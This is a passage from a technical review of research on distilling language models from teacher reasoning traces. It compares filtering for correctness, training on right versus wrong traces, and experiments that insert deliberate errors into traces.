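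Of these teams, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) came closest to holding difficulty constant, in an experiment reported in *Klear-Reasoner*. They took traces from Hugging Face's OpenR1 mathematics data, which have correctness labels, and used a model's ratings to divide them into easy and hard groups. Within each group, they trained one student model on correct traces and another on a mixture of correct and wrong ones.

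Students trained on easy problems scored 45.0% on AIME 2024 with correct traces and 40.2% with the mixture. When the training problems were hard, the mixture did better, at 47.3% compared with 45.6% for correct traces. AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench showed the same reversal, but with gaps of about one point or less.

The direction is consistent, but the mixture's advantage on AIME 2024 is half a problem out of 30. Dividing the data into two groups also leaves some of the original imbalance, because the correct traces for hard problems will still tend to come from the less hard ones. The results are better evidence that wrong traces did little or no harm on hard problems than that they helped.

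Su and colleagues think that wrong traces help the student distinguish valid reasoning from invalid by providing a contrast. That seems unlikely with plain supervised fine-tuning, which treats both kinds alike. But their decision not to filter doesn't depend on this explanation. They found that 88% of their full training data was hard, so they trained on 1.5 million examples without filtering.

### Where filtering helped

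Some of the most careful evidence for filtering concerns short programs with no reasoning traces. In Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), *Don't Repeat Yourself*, a model writes five solutions to each coding problem, each time seeing its earlier solutions and trying a different approach. The researchers then fine-tune the same model on all five. This method, called DRY-SFT, is meant to improve coverage (pass@k for a large k).

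To test a correctness filter, they trained on half the problems in each of three benchmarks and measured performance on the other half. The changes in the table are in percentage points, and a positive number means performance was better with the filter.

| Benchmark | Solutions kept | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
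| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | +1.6 | +3.2 |

Filtering improved single-attempt accuracy on all three benchmarks, and the 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero, two of them narrowly. Coverage barely changed on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but it rose by 3.2 points (interval 0.8 to 5.8) on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. The filter had discarded 72% of the solutions there, so the student did better with only the remaining 28%.

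The filter may not fully explain the better single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). DRY-SFT itself lowers pass@1, and in a separate experiment the drop tended to grow as the researchers trained on more solutions per problem. They did not replace the discarded solutions, so the filtered model trained for fewer steps and might have kept more of its original accuracy for that reason alone. They also trained only one model for each condition, and the confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

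If the benefit is real, the form and source of the data could explain the difference from Ahmad and colleagues' result. A short program that fails its tests gives a model much less to learn from than one of R1's long traces, and Fithian and colleagues' model wrote its own training data instead of learning from a stronger teacher.

Filtering also seems to help when training agents to operate websites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one trained on all 2,999 recorded attempts at web tasks and the other on the 2,322 that a judge model classed as successful. The version trained on the filtered set succeeded on 41.5% of 381 tasks, against 37.0% for the full set, a difference of about 17 tasks. The teacher had succeeded on 77% of its attempts, whereas only 34% of R1's code had passed, so there were fewer hard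 examples for the filter to remove.

Filtering can also help more when the model is trained only briefly. Hugging Face started with 200,000 randomly chosen mathematics traces and made five filtered sets, using a checking program, a language model as judge, or both. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set for a single pass. After 40 training steps, the model trained on the strictest set, with 71,200 traces, scored 72% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, compared with 61% for the model trained on the unfiltered data.

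That gap shrank as training went on, and the unfiltered data stayed competitive. Here too, the sets differed in more than correctness. The checking program seemed to favor problems with numerical answers, so filtering probably changed the kinds of problems as well as their number.

Researchers noticed the same trade-off between quality and quantity before long reasoning traces existed. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports that, on a task about dates, 28% of a teacher's right-answer traces contained incorrect reasoning when checked by hand. Students trained on the hand-checked traces did 5% to 8% better than students trained on the same number of traces filtered only by answer. But hand-checking also shrinks the training set, which can offset the gain. For similar reasons, Hugging Face recommended a loose filter that kept a trace if either the program or the judge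 accepted it, which preserved 154,000 of the 200,000.

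## Direct comparisons of training on right and wrong traces

Three studies trained the same student models on right-answer traces and on wrong-answer traces from the same teacher. On most tasks, students trained on wrong traces scored within a few points of students trained on right ones, and sometimes higher. The clearest exception is Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that the students could barely solve before training, where right traces led to about twice the accuracy of wrong ones. None of the studies fully separates correctness from problem difficulty, which also complicated the ablations of the correctness filter.

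### Human solutions, right traces and wrong traces

Chandra and colleagues compared training on human-written solutions, right-answer traces from the open model Gemma-2-27B-IT, and wrong-answer traces from the same model. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, MBPP (a set of about 1,000 short Python programming problems), and Countdown. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

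The table shows each student's highest test accuracy during training, in percent. The "untrained" column shows the student's score with either zero or four examples in the prompt, whichever was higher.

| Task | Student | Untrained | Human | Wrong traces | Right traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
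| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Wrong traces beat human solutions in seven of the nine comparisons. The two exceptions are Qwen on GSM8K and MATH, where it was already strong and no training data changed its score by more than three points. Wrong traces trailed right traces in eight of the twelve comparisons and never led by more than two points.

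On MATH, Gemma and Llama did no better after training on human solutions than they had with four examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, so the human solutions were a weak baseline. The comparison between right and wrong traces is better evidence about the effect of correctness, because the same teacher wrote both.

For Gemma on MATH, the ranking of the data types is reliable. Over five training runs with different random seeds, its peak accuracy averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong traces and 22.3% with right traces, with all standard deviations below one point. Llama's one-point advantage in peak accuracy from wrong traces on MATH is much less convincing, because wrong traces gave it the lowest average accuracy, at 15%, compared with 17% for human solutions and 18% for right traces.

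On Countdown, models trained on wrong traces reached accuracies of 16% to 21%, compared with 34% to 38% for models trained on right traces. Measured from the untrained scores in the table, wrong traces produced 23% to 36% of the improvement that right traces did. Chandra and colleagues kept only the wrong traces whose final expression followed the rules of the puzzle, which made them better than a random selection.

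In one example, the task is to make 57 from the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86. The right trace ends with 86 − 50 + 63 − 42. The wrong trace tries a few combinations and then gives 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31, as its final answer. Its arithmetic is mostly correct, but a student model that imitates it learns to submit an expression that misses the target.

The right and wrong sets didn't cover exactly the same problems. For GSM8K, the team had wrong traces for only 594 problems, so it drew 594 right traces at random from a pool of 6,913. The wrong set therefore covered problems that the teacher sometimes failed, while most of the right set probably covered easier ones. For MBPP, 250 of the 354 problems in the right set were also in the wrong set. Training on wrong traces gave slightly better results than training on right ones for two students on GSM8K, where the problems were poorly matched,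 and worse results for all three on MBPP, where they were matched much better. The tasks differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if the wrong sets benefited from having harder problems.

Chandra and colleagues also trained students on traces that the students had written themselves. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% on MATH with its own right traces, 17% with human solutions, and 15% with its own wrong traces. Llama reached 23% with its own right traces and 20% with its wrong ones. Gemma had produced 7,044 usable wrong traces and only 1,295 right ones, so a shortage of wrong traces can't explain the result. The result supports the view of Setlur and colleagues that a student gains little from imitating its own mistakes. It also shows that similarity to the student's writing isn't enough to make a trace useful, since the student wrote the wrong traces itself.

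### Rewording the human solutions

To test closeness more directly, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT rewrite the human solutions in its own words while keeping the same logical steps. Gemma-2-2B scored 20% on MATH after training on the reworded solutions, up from 17% with the originals. The larger Gemma-2-9B rose from 30% to 37%, which was higher than its score with right traces (34%) or wrong ones (32%). Rewording the human code for MBPP also raised all three students' scores, by 5 to 18 points.

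Rewording clearly helped, but it's less clear that closeness was the reason. The team measured closeness by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which is lower for text the model finds more predictable. Rewording reduced perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, a fall of about 0.03 in average surprisal. When training began, Gemma-2-2B's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the right traces, a gap of 0.29. Rewording closed half of the gap in accuracy but seems to have closed only about a tenth of the gap in predictability, though the perplexity and loss figures may not be strictly comparable.

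Answer format may explain some of the rest. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the reworded solution ends with the sentence specified in the test prompt ("Final Answer: The final answer is…"), and the human solution does not. A student trained on the reworded version would get more practice writing answers that the checking program can read.

The MBPP scores also suggest that something about the human solutions made them less useful for training. Qwen scored 28% after training on human code and between 45% and 47% after training on wrong, right or reworded code. Since even failing programs produced most of this improvement, the human code must have differed in more than correctness, perhaps in style or layout.

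### 48,000 traces for 3,000 problems

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found a much smaller difference between training on right and wrong traces. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems, randomly chosen from a set of competition-style mathematics problems, 16 times each. This gave 22,222 right traces and 25,778 wrong ones, and they trained each student model on either the right traces or the wrong ones.

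The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with the standard training loss. The last three columns are pass@16.

| Student | Untrained | Right | Wrong | Untrained, pass@16 | Right, pass@16 | Wrong, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 62.8 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
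| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 49.3 | 60.7 | 59.8 |

On average, students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on right ones, and improved 94.7% as much. The second figure is more informative because the first includes accuracy the students already had before training. With the standard loss, Llama improved only 79% as much when trained on wrong traces. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, the two groups' average scores were within about one point of each other.

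Yu and colleagues did not match the two sets for size or difficulty. The set of wrong traces is 16% larger, and although both sets draw on the same 3,000 problems, the problems in the wrong set tend to be harder. Both differences could have improved the results of training on wrong traces.

Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty mattered little here. For each student, they selected problems it had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They sampled enough traces for these problems to match the size of the main data set. The students improved about as much as they did with traces for the 3,000 random problems. If very easy problems work about as well as a random selection, the harder problems in the wrong set probably gave it only a small advantage. This evidence is indirect, because these students were larger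 than the ones in the main comparison.

The number of different problems made little difference either. Trained only on right traces, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% whether the team sampled 128 traces for each of 500 problems or 4 for each of 16,000. By contrast, Guha and colleagues and Tong and colleagues found that difficulty had large effects.

Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model how to break a problem into parts, link the steps, and keep a long derivation going. They call this the Behavioral Hypothesis. One of their examples is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004, in which neighboring terms cancel to leave 502. A wrong trace starts its index at 2 instead of 1 and therefore ends with 503/2, but it still uses the cancellation and writes out the pattern, a method that would work on other problems of this kind.

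Students were also tested on the same problems they had trained on. If a student had memorized the wrong answers, its accuracy on these problems should have fallen. Instead, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong traces, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. Each problem had up to 16 wrong traces, so students often had no single wrong answer to memorize. The result might have been different if the teacher had kept making the same mistake.

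### Adding wrong traces when right ones are scarce

The most relevant experiment for a developer with few right traces is by Yu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 right traces, either alone or mixed with increasing numbers of wrong ones. Its average score on the mathematics benchmarks was 20.4% with the right traces alone and 26.4% with five wrong traces added for every right one. The model scored almost the same (26.5%) when trained on all 22,222 right traces, although it made only 3 passes through that set, compared with 15 through the small mixture.

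The mixture had six times as many traces as the original 512, so the student also saw far more text. The experiment shows that adding wrong traces is better than adding nothing, but not that they are as good as the same number of extra right traces. The benefit was greatest when right traces were scarce, which is when developers would need it most, and it shrank as the number of right traces increased.

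Yu and colleagues repeated their main comparison with a different training loss. For a token with probability $p$, it replaces $-\log p$ with $-p$. The gradients of the two are related by

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p)$$

so the standard loss gives much more weight to tokens that the student finds unlikely. If wrong traces did harm mainly through surprising mistakes, the alternative loss should have reduced that harm. The average gap between right and wrong traces did shrink, but only from 1.0 to 0.8 points. The alternative also worked badly on long traces. With right traces averaging about 9,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.0% with it and 46.4% with the standard loss.

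### Performance outside the training domain

Tian and colleagues make the strongest claim for wrong traces, that models trained on them generalize better than models trained on right ones. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for mathematics problems and for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They dropped traces longer than 8,192 tokens and took equal numbers of right and wrong ones, about 3,600 of each for mathematics and 8,700 for MMLU. They don't describe matching the two sets by problem or difficulty.

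Tian and colleagues trained five student models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, for 20 passes over the data. The table shows scores averaged over the five students. The general tests are MMLU and two other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the last group has one test of planning and one of medical knowledge. GLOW is a method for weighting the traces, which they developed after these comparisons.

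| Trained on | Tested on | Right only | Wrong only | Both | Both, with GLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 50.4 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics | General | 53.4 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Planning and medicine | 53.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| MMLU | Mathematics | 44.5 | 46.5 | 45.2 | 49.0 |
| MMLU | General | 64.4 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| MMLU | Planning and medicine | 57.7 | 59.0 | 58.6 | 60.6 |

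Training on wrong traces gave better results than training on right traces outside the training domain, and slightly worse results within it. The largest advantage was on general tests, where the five students scored 12 points higher on average after training on wrong mathematics traces than after training on right ones, and each scored at least 9.8 points higher. The other advantages outside the training domain averaged between 1.3 and 4.1 points.

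But many of these "wrong" mathematics traces may have been right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sorted them by type of error, put 71% in a single category, faults in the grading rather than the reasoning. It attributed 2,232 cases to a wrong answer key and 367 to the checking program misreading the answer. That leaves 1,061 traces, or 29%, with an error of their own. Gemini may have overcounted wrong keys, but they are common enough in large collections of problems that its classification is plausible.

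Gemini attributed only 23% of the MMLU cases to grading errors, so most of these traces probably contained real errors. They produced much smaller advantages outside the training domain. The set with fewer real errors therefore gave the largest benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors themselves improve generalization.

Something else about the problems or their answers may be responsible. The checking program may have favored numerical answers, as happened in Hugging Face's data. The right set would then contain more numerical answers, and the wrong set a wider range. A student trained for 20 passes on answers of one kind might lose some of its ability to choose a lettered option. The largest gap in the study is on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with many options per question, where the students averaged 36.6% after training on right mathematics traces and 54.1% after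 training on wrong ones. This possible explanation would also account for why the mixture of right and wrong traces did as well as the wrong traces alone.

Tian and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of the errors, citing 22 recurring patterns within their nine categories. They argue that a student model that sees many kinds of failure learns what stays the same across them, while right traces all follow a few templates. But they sorted only the wrong traces, so they have no comparable measurement of how varied the right ones were.

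Entropy rose by a similar amount inside and outside the training domain. After training on wrong mathematics traces, it averaged 1.01 on mathematics problems and 0.92 on others, compared with 0.75 and 0.67 after training on right ones. Students trained on wrong traces also used words such as "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, and wrote fewer digits. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reasoning became about 5% longer and the final answers slightly shorter, so longer output alone doesn't explain the difference.

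Higher entropy could mean that a student model tries more approaches, or only that its predictions are less certain. If exploration were the main benefit, the advantage of training on wrong traces should grow when the student has more attempts. But on three tests outside mathematics, the advantage shrank from 4.3 points with 4 attempts to 2.1 points with 32. Scores at 32 attempts were above 80%, which left less room for a gap. In the published version of the paper, Tian and colleagues treat the entropy results as suggestive evidence of a mechanism, not proof.

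### Weighting traces by how slowly the student learns them

Tian and colleagues designed GLOW (gain-based loss weighting) to train on right and wrong traces together without filtering. After each pass through the data, it measures how much the loss on each trace has fallen. If $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss on trace $i$ in pass $t$, the fall is $\Delta_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}$, and the weight of that trace is

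$$w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\left(1 - \sigma\left(\beta \Delta_i^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. In the first pass, every trace has a weight of 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, a trace whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.5, one whose loss has fallen by 0.1 gets 0.23, and one whose loss has fallen by 0.3 gets 0.03. Training then concentrates on the traces that the student is learning most slowly.

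GLOW needs no answer key, so developers could use it on unverified traces, but it tends to give more weight to wrong traces early in training. Tian and colleagues checked the highest-weighted trace at each training step. The share of these traces that were wrong peaked early at between 75% and 80%, then fell towards half.

For Qwen2.5-7B, training with GLOW scored an average of 2.14 points higher than ordinary training on the same mixture. Tian and colleagues also report a 5.51% improvement outside the training domain over training on right traces alone, but most of this kind of gain comes from including the wrong traces. On the general tests, for example, the student trained on mathematics scored 51.4% with right traces only, 65.6% with the mixture, and 67.3% with the mixture and GLOW.

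The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Afterward, the student first trained with GLOW scored 76.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.8% for one first trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

Giving more weight to slowly learned traces may help the model learn unfamiliar methods, but it also risks giving more weight to random mistakes that no student could predict. Both can make a trace slow to learn, and GLOW treats them the same way. The mathematics data can't be used to judge how serious this risk is if most of the traces marked wrong were in fact right. The MMLU data is a better test, and GLOW improved the scores there too.

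### Why correctness matters more on some tasks

Results on Countdown and on Yu and colleagues' benchmarks probably differ mainly because of what the students could already do. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 6.9% of the benchmark problems in a single attempt, but it solved 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on right traces almost quadrupled the single-attempt score but raised the 16-attempt score only to 57.5%. The student could already solve many of the problems occasionally, and training mostly made it solve them more reliably. Training on wrong traces can improve reliability nearly as much, because they show the same way of working as right ones.

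Before training on Countdown, the students solved none of the puzzles without examples and between 6% and 16% with four examples. They had to learn more of the skill from the traces, so it mattered more whether the traces demonstrated it correctly. Problems that a student rarely or never solves in repeated attempts are closer to this case than to Yu and colleagues' benchmarks.

Tasks also differ in how much of a trace remains useful after a mistake. In one of Tian and colleagues' wrong traces, the model reads the scale of a graph as 40 miles per unit instead of 20, then divides distance by time correctly and gets a speed of 64 miles per hour, twice the true value. A student can still learn from it how to calculate an average speed. A failed Countdown trace is less useful, since each puzzle needs its own combination of numbers and the main skill is to keep searching until one works. Short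 programs may be in between. Models trained on wrong MBPP solutions scored two to six points lower than those trained on right ones, but Ahmad and colleagues found no such disadvantage for failed solutions that came with R1's long reasoning.

Yu and colleagues' results don't support reading that contrast as a general rule that errors do less harm in longer traces, where each one is a smaller part of the text. When they had Qwen3-4B write traces averaging about 9,000 tokens instead of 1,300, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.5% with right traces and 44.4% with wrong ones. With the shorter traces, it had scored slightly higher with wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the gap was about half a point at either length.

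The choice of teacher seems to affect the overall quality of the traces more than the gap between right and wrong ones. When Yu and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B with Gemma3-12B-it, which is from a different family, the gap was still below one point for both students they tested. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-2B scored four points higher on MATH with right traces than with wrong ones, whether the traces were its own or came from the much larger Gemma model. But the larger model's traces led to higher scores in both cases, and its wrong traces, unlike the smaller model's, led to higher scores than the human solutions.

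A stronger teacher also tends to make smaller mistakes. Yu and colleagues note that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, and that their conclusions apply best to slips in otherwise sound reasoning. Their wrong set must also include traces for problems that the teacher failed in all 16 attempts. Those traces may contain worse errors, but Yu and colleagues don't report how well students learn from them alone.

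## Experiments that insert chosen errors into traces

When researchers collect a teacher's wrong traces, they can't control which errors the traces contain, and the traces tend to come from harder problems. Some experiments avoid both difficulties by inserting chosen errors into correct traces. The problems stay the same, and the researchers know how many traces have an error, where it is and what kind it is. However, these errors may not resemble the ones a model makes on its own.

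### Local and propagating errors in arithmetic

Havrilla and Iyer ran an early experiment of this kind. They wrote a program that did arithmetic by the methods taught in school and recorded each step, such as the two digits it was adding and the carry. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a 410-million-parameter model, on sets of 20,000 traces. The tasks included adding numbers of up to 10 digits, a mixture of all four operations, and finding the median of a list. The model got 97% of the median problems right when it trained on error-free traces, compared with 31% when it trained on the answers alone.

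The program created local errors, which the paper calls static noise, by changing some of the digits or deleting some of the lines in a finished, correct trace. It created propagating errors, or dynamic noise, by changing numbers partway through the calculation and continuing from the wrong values.

The model learned addition perfectly even when the program had changed 70% of the digits in every trace, but it learned nothing at 90%. A short calculation suggests why the limit is so high. If a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine, then at 70% the correct digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong digit less than 8% of the time, so a model that writes the most probable digit will be right. At 90%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the traces contain no information about the correct one.

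Random errors average out like this only over many examples. When Havrilla and Iyer put six worked additions in a prompt for GPT-4, instead of fine-tuning a model on thousands, GPT-4's accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of examples with changed digits.

Propagating errors did much more damage. Rates above 50% destroyed performance on every task, and above 30% the model could no longer reliably learn the division by two that some medians require. However, the rates for the two kinds of error aren't comparable, because a single early error that propagates makes much of the later text wrong. In a trace that creates ten numbers, a 30% rate leaves all ten intact only about 3% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that propagating errors are worse at the same rate, but not that they are worse for the same amount of wrong text.

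Deleting most of a trace hurt accuracy more than deleting all of it. When the program deleted 75% of the lines from every trace, leaving unpredictable gaps, accuracy on addition fell to about 60%. When it deleted every line and left only the answer, accuracy was 91%.

Havrilla and Iyer advise developers to remove traces with many propagating errors and to worry less about local ones. They suggest that traces from large models probably contain mostly local errors, because these models tend to get the overall approach right and the details wrong. They didn't test this, and it is least likely to be true of problems the teacher can't solve.

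### Changed digits and rearranged steps

A year later, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues tried similar changes on a much larger model and on ordinary mathematical prose. They made many altered copies of a set of 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each copy, and averaged each resulting model's scores across four mathematics benchmarks.

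To change the content of steps, the team replaced digits with random ones or removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". To change the sequence of steps, the team used a language model to divide each trace into steps, then shuffled some, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems' traces. The sequence changes left the written solution after the reasoning intact.

The model averaged 66.3% after training on the unaltered traces. Before training, its four scores averaged 54.2%, although the paper's table gives the average as 56.7%.

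| Change to the traces | Average score by share changed |
|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 20%: 64.5; 50%: 64.2; 70%: 62.0; 100%: 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 20%: 62.3; 50%: 65.9; 100%: 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 57.2; 100%: 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 53.5; 100%: 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 33%: 63.7; 67%: 52.0; 100%: 44.5 |

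Differences of two or three points in this table mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as the much larger benchmarks, so one AIME problem moves the average by 0.8 points. In the same study, a model trained on naturally wrong traces averaged 63.1%, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points it lost. This is consistent with the small gaps that Yu and colleagues later found with newer models.

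The effects of rearranging steps are too large to dismiss in this way. After training on fully shuffled traces, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on traces with borrowed steps referred to a "Case 2" when there was no Case 1. Deleting steps also made the responses shorter, which could explain part of the drop in scores. But replacing steps lowered scores even more, while keeping the traces at about their original length.

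Every borrowed step came from a correct trace, but it did harm because it didn't follow from the text before it in the new trace. This taught the model a wrong connection even if every statement in the step was true. When the team replaced a third of the steps, the proper next step still usually followed, and the model lost only 2.6 points. When they replaced two-thirds, the proper next step usually didn't follow, and the model scored lower than before training.

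The lowest score in the table came from changing content, although the paper's subtitle says that "structure, not content, is what matters". Training on traces with every digit randomized lowered the model's score on MATH-500 to 5.4%, from 84.8% before training. The arithmetic is similar to that in the addition experiment. When 70% of digits are randomized, each digit has a 37% chance of being correct, because some random replacements match the original. A three-digit number is then correct only about 5% of the time, but the correct digit is still the most common one in each position. When all digits are randomized, the correct digit is no more common than any other.

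Li and colleagues changed the digits after QwQ had finished its reasoning, so no later step used the wrong digits. The model therefore tolerated random, isolated errors, but the experiment did not test inserted errors that propagate.

### Adding traces with invented formulas

Chandra and colleagues tested errors that run through a whole solution. They asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to write completely flawed solutions to MATH training problems, and sampled again whenever the model reached the right answer anyway. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, so the correct answer for 4 gallons is 3. The flawed solution correctly divides 24 by 32, but then multiplies the result by the square root of the number of lemons, later divides by the cube root of the number of gallons, and ends with 9.26 lemons. The team read a selection of these traces and found made-up formulas and false lemmas throughout.

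The team mixed flawed traces with right-answer traces from the same model in different proportions and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on each mixture. The table shows the highest accuracy Gemma reached on MATH problems during training. When fine-tuned on human-written solutions, Gemma reached 17%.

| Share of flawed traces | Accuracy | Compared with human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | +6 points |
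| 25% | 18% | +1 |
| 50% | 14% | −3 |
| 75% | 12% | −5 |
| 100% | 8% | −9 |

Before training, the model solved 12% of the problems without examples in its prompt. Training only on flawed traces therefore made it worse, and training on a mixture with 75% flawed traces didn't improve it. If the flawed traces replaced correct ones, having fewer correct traces may explain some of the decline in the middle of the table, but it can't explain the fall below 12%.

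This is the clearest test so far of the idea that wrong traces help because many of their steps are sound. The same model generated both kinds of trace for problems from the same collection. Both kinds were also about equally predictable to Gemma-2-2B, whose average loss at the start of training was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mixture. The mixtures differed mainly in their share of sound reasoning, and the gains shrank as that share fell.

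Training on only the teacher's ordinary wrong-answer traces led to an accuracy of 19%, which made them about as useful as a set of right-answer traces with a fifth replaced by nonsense. The scores are too coarse for that fraction to be exact, but ordinary wrong traces are clearly much closer in usefulness to correct traces than to deliberately flawed ones. Results about wrong-answer traces from a capable teacher therefore can't show that errors in general are harmless.

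### Six kinds of error in school word problems

The most systematic of these experiments is by Misra and colleagues, who modeled the errors they inserted on real ones. They ran reinforcement learning on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and collected 601 of its wrong traces. They read 30 of the traces and listed six kinds of error, then two of the researchers sorted the rest. About 93.5% of the traces fitted at least one kind.

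A program inserted these errors into GSM8K's correct solutions. It changed one equation, recalculated the later equations that used its result, and rewrote the final answer. This worked for 6,913 of the 7,473 solutions. The others skipped steps, so the program couldn't follow a number from one line to the next.

In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and six students have both. The question is how many students are in the class. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12, then multiplies by 3/2 to get 18. The paper gives these six corrupted versions.

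| Error | First equation | Second equation |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
| Unnecessary operation | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
| Real number in the wrong place | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
| Missing operation | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 |

The team inserted each of the six kinds of error into either the first or the last equation. They paired traces with final answers in three ways: a wrong trace with a wrong answer, a wrong trace with the correct answer restored by the program, and a correct trace with a wrong answer substituted by the program. They also varied the share of corrupted traces from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. With one uncorrupted set for comparison, this makes $6 \times 2 \times 3 \times 10 + 1 = 361$ training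 sets.

The team fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B on each set and measured the percentage of GSM8K test problems each copy solved within two attempts. The copy trained on correct solutions solved 43.61%. The average fell steadily as the share of corrupted traces grew, reaching 13.80% when every trace was corrupted.

Within that average, scores fell most with correct traces and wrong answers, less when both were wrong, and least with wrong traces and correct answers. The grading program checked only the final answer, so these results don't show that a wrong answer harms a student's reasoning more than wrong reasoning does. A student that learned from correct traces with wrong answers to reason perfectly and then write a different number would score zero.

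The worst single training set lowered accuracy by 43.57 points, to almost exactly zero. If all the fully corrupted sets with correct traces and wrong answers scored near zero, the other two pairings would average about 21%, close to the 22% of problems the untrained model had solved in a single attempt. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether corrupted reasoning made the model worse or only failed to teach it anything.

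Similar caution applies to the good results from wrong traces with correct answers. A student model may have learned to ignore the equation it had just written and work out the answer some other way, as happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments with corrupted intermediate steps.

Corrupting the first equation lowered scores more than corrupting the last one. We would expect this if much of the harm comes from propagation, because an error in the first equation can make every later line wrong, while an error in the last affects only that line and the answer.

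All six kinds of error lowered scores, but invented numbers did so most slowly. This is compatible with the damage done by invented formulas in Chandra and colleagues' test, because the two kinds of error are very different. To invent a number, the program replaced one number in the equation with a random value between 1 and 1,000, so the trace still showed the right operation and correct arithmetic. In the table above, the trace with the invented 8 shows the right method for a class in which eight students have both features. An invented formula gets the method wrong, and a student model that learns it will apply it to other problems.

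The randomness of the invented numbers may also have helped, because it gave the student no consistent wrong rule to learn, unlike swapping multiplication for division. But randomness can't be the whole explanation, because the miscalculations were also random and did more harm than the invented numbers.

### Recovery through reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues then trained every model further on the original GSM8K problems, using reinforcement learning with checked answers. This brought average scores back to about 60% at every level of corruption. Models first fine-tuned on correct solutions reached 60.71%, and no other group scored more than 1.83 points below that. A model's score after fine-tuning was almost uncorrelated with its score after reinforcement learning (between −0.06 and zero).

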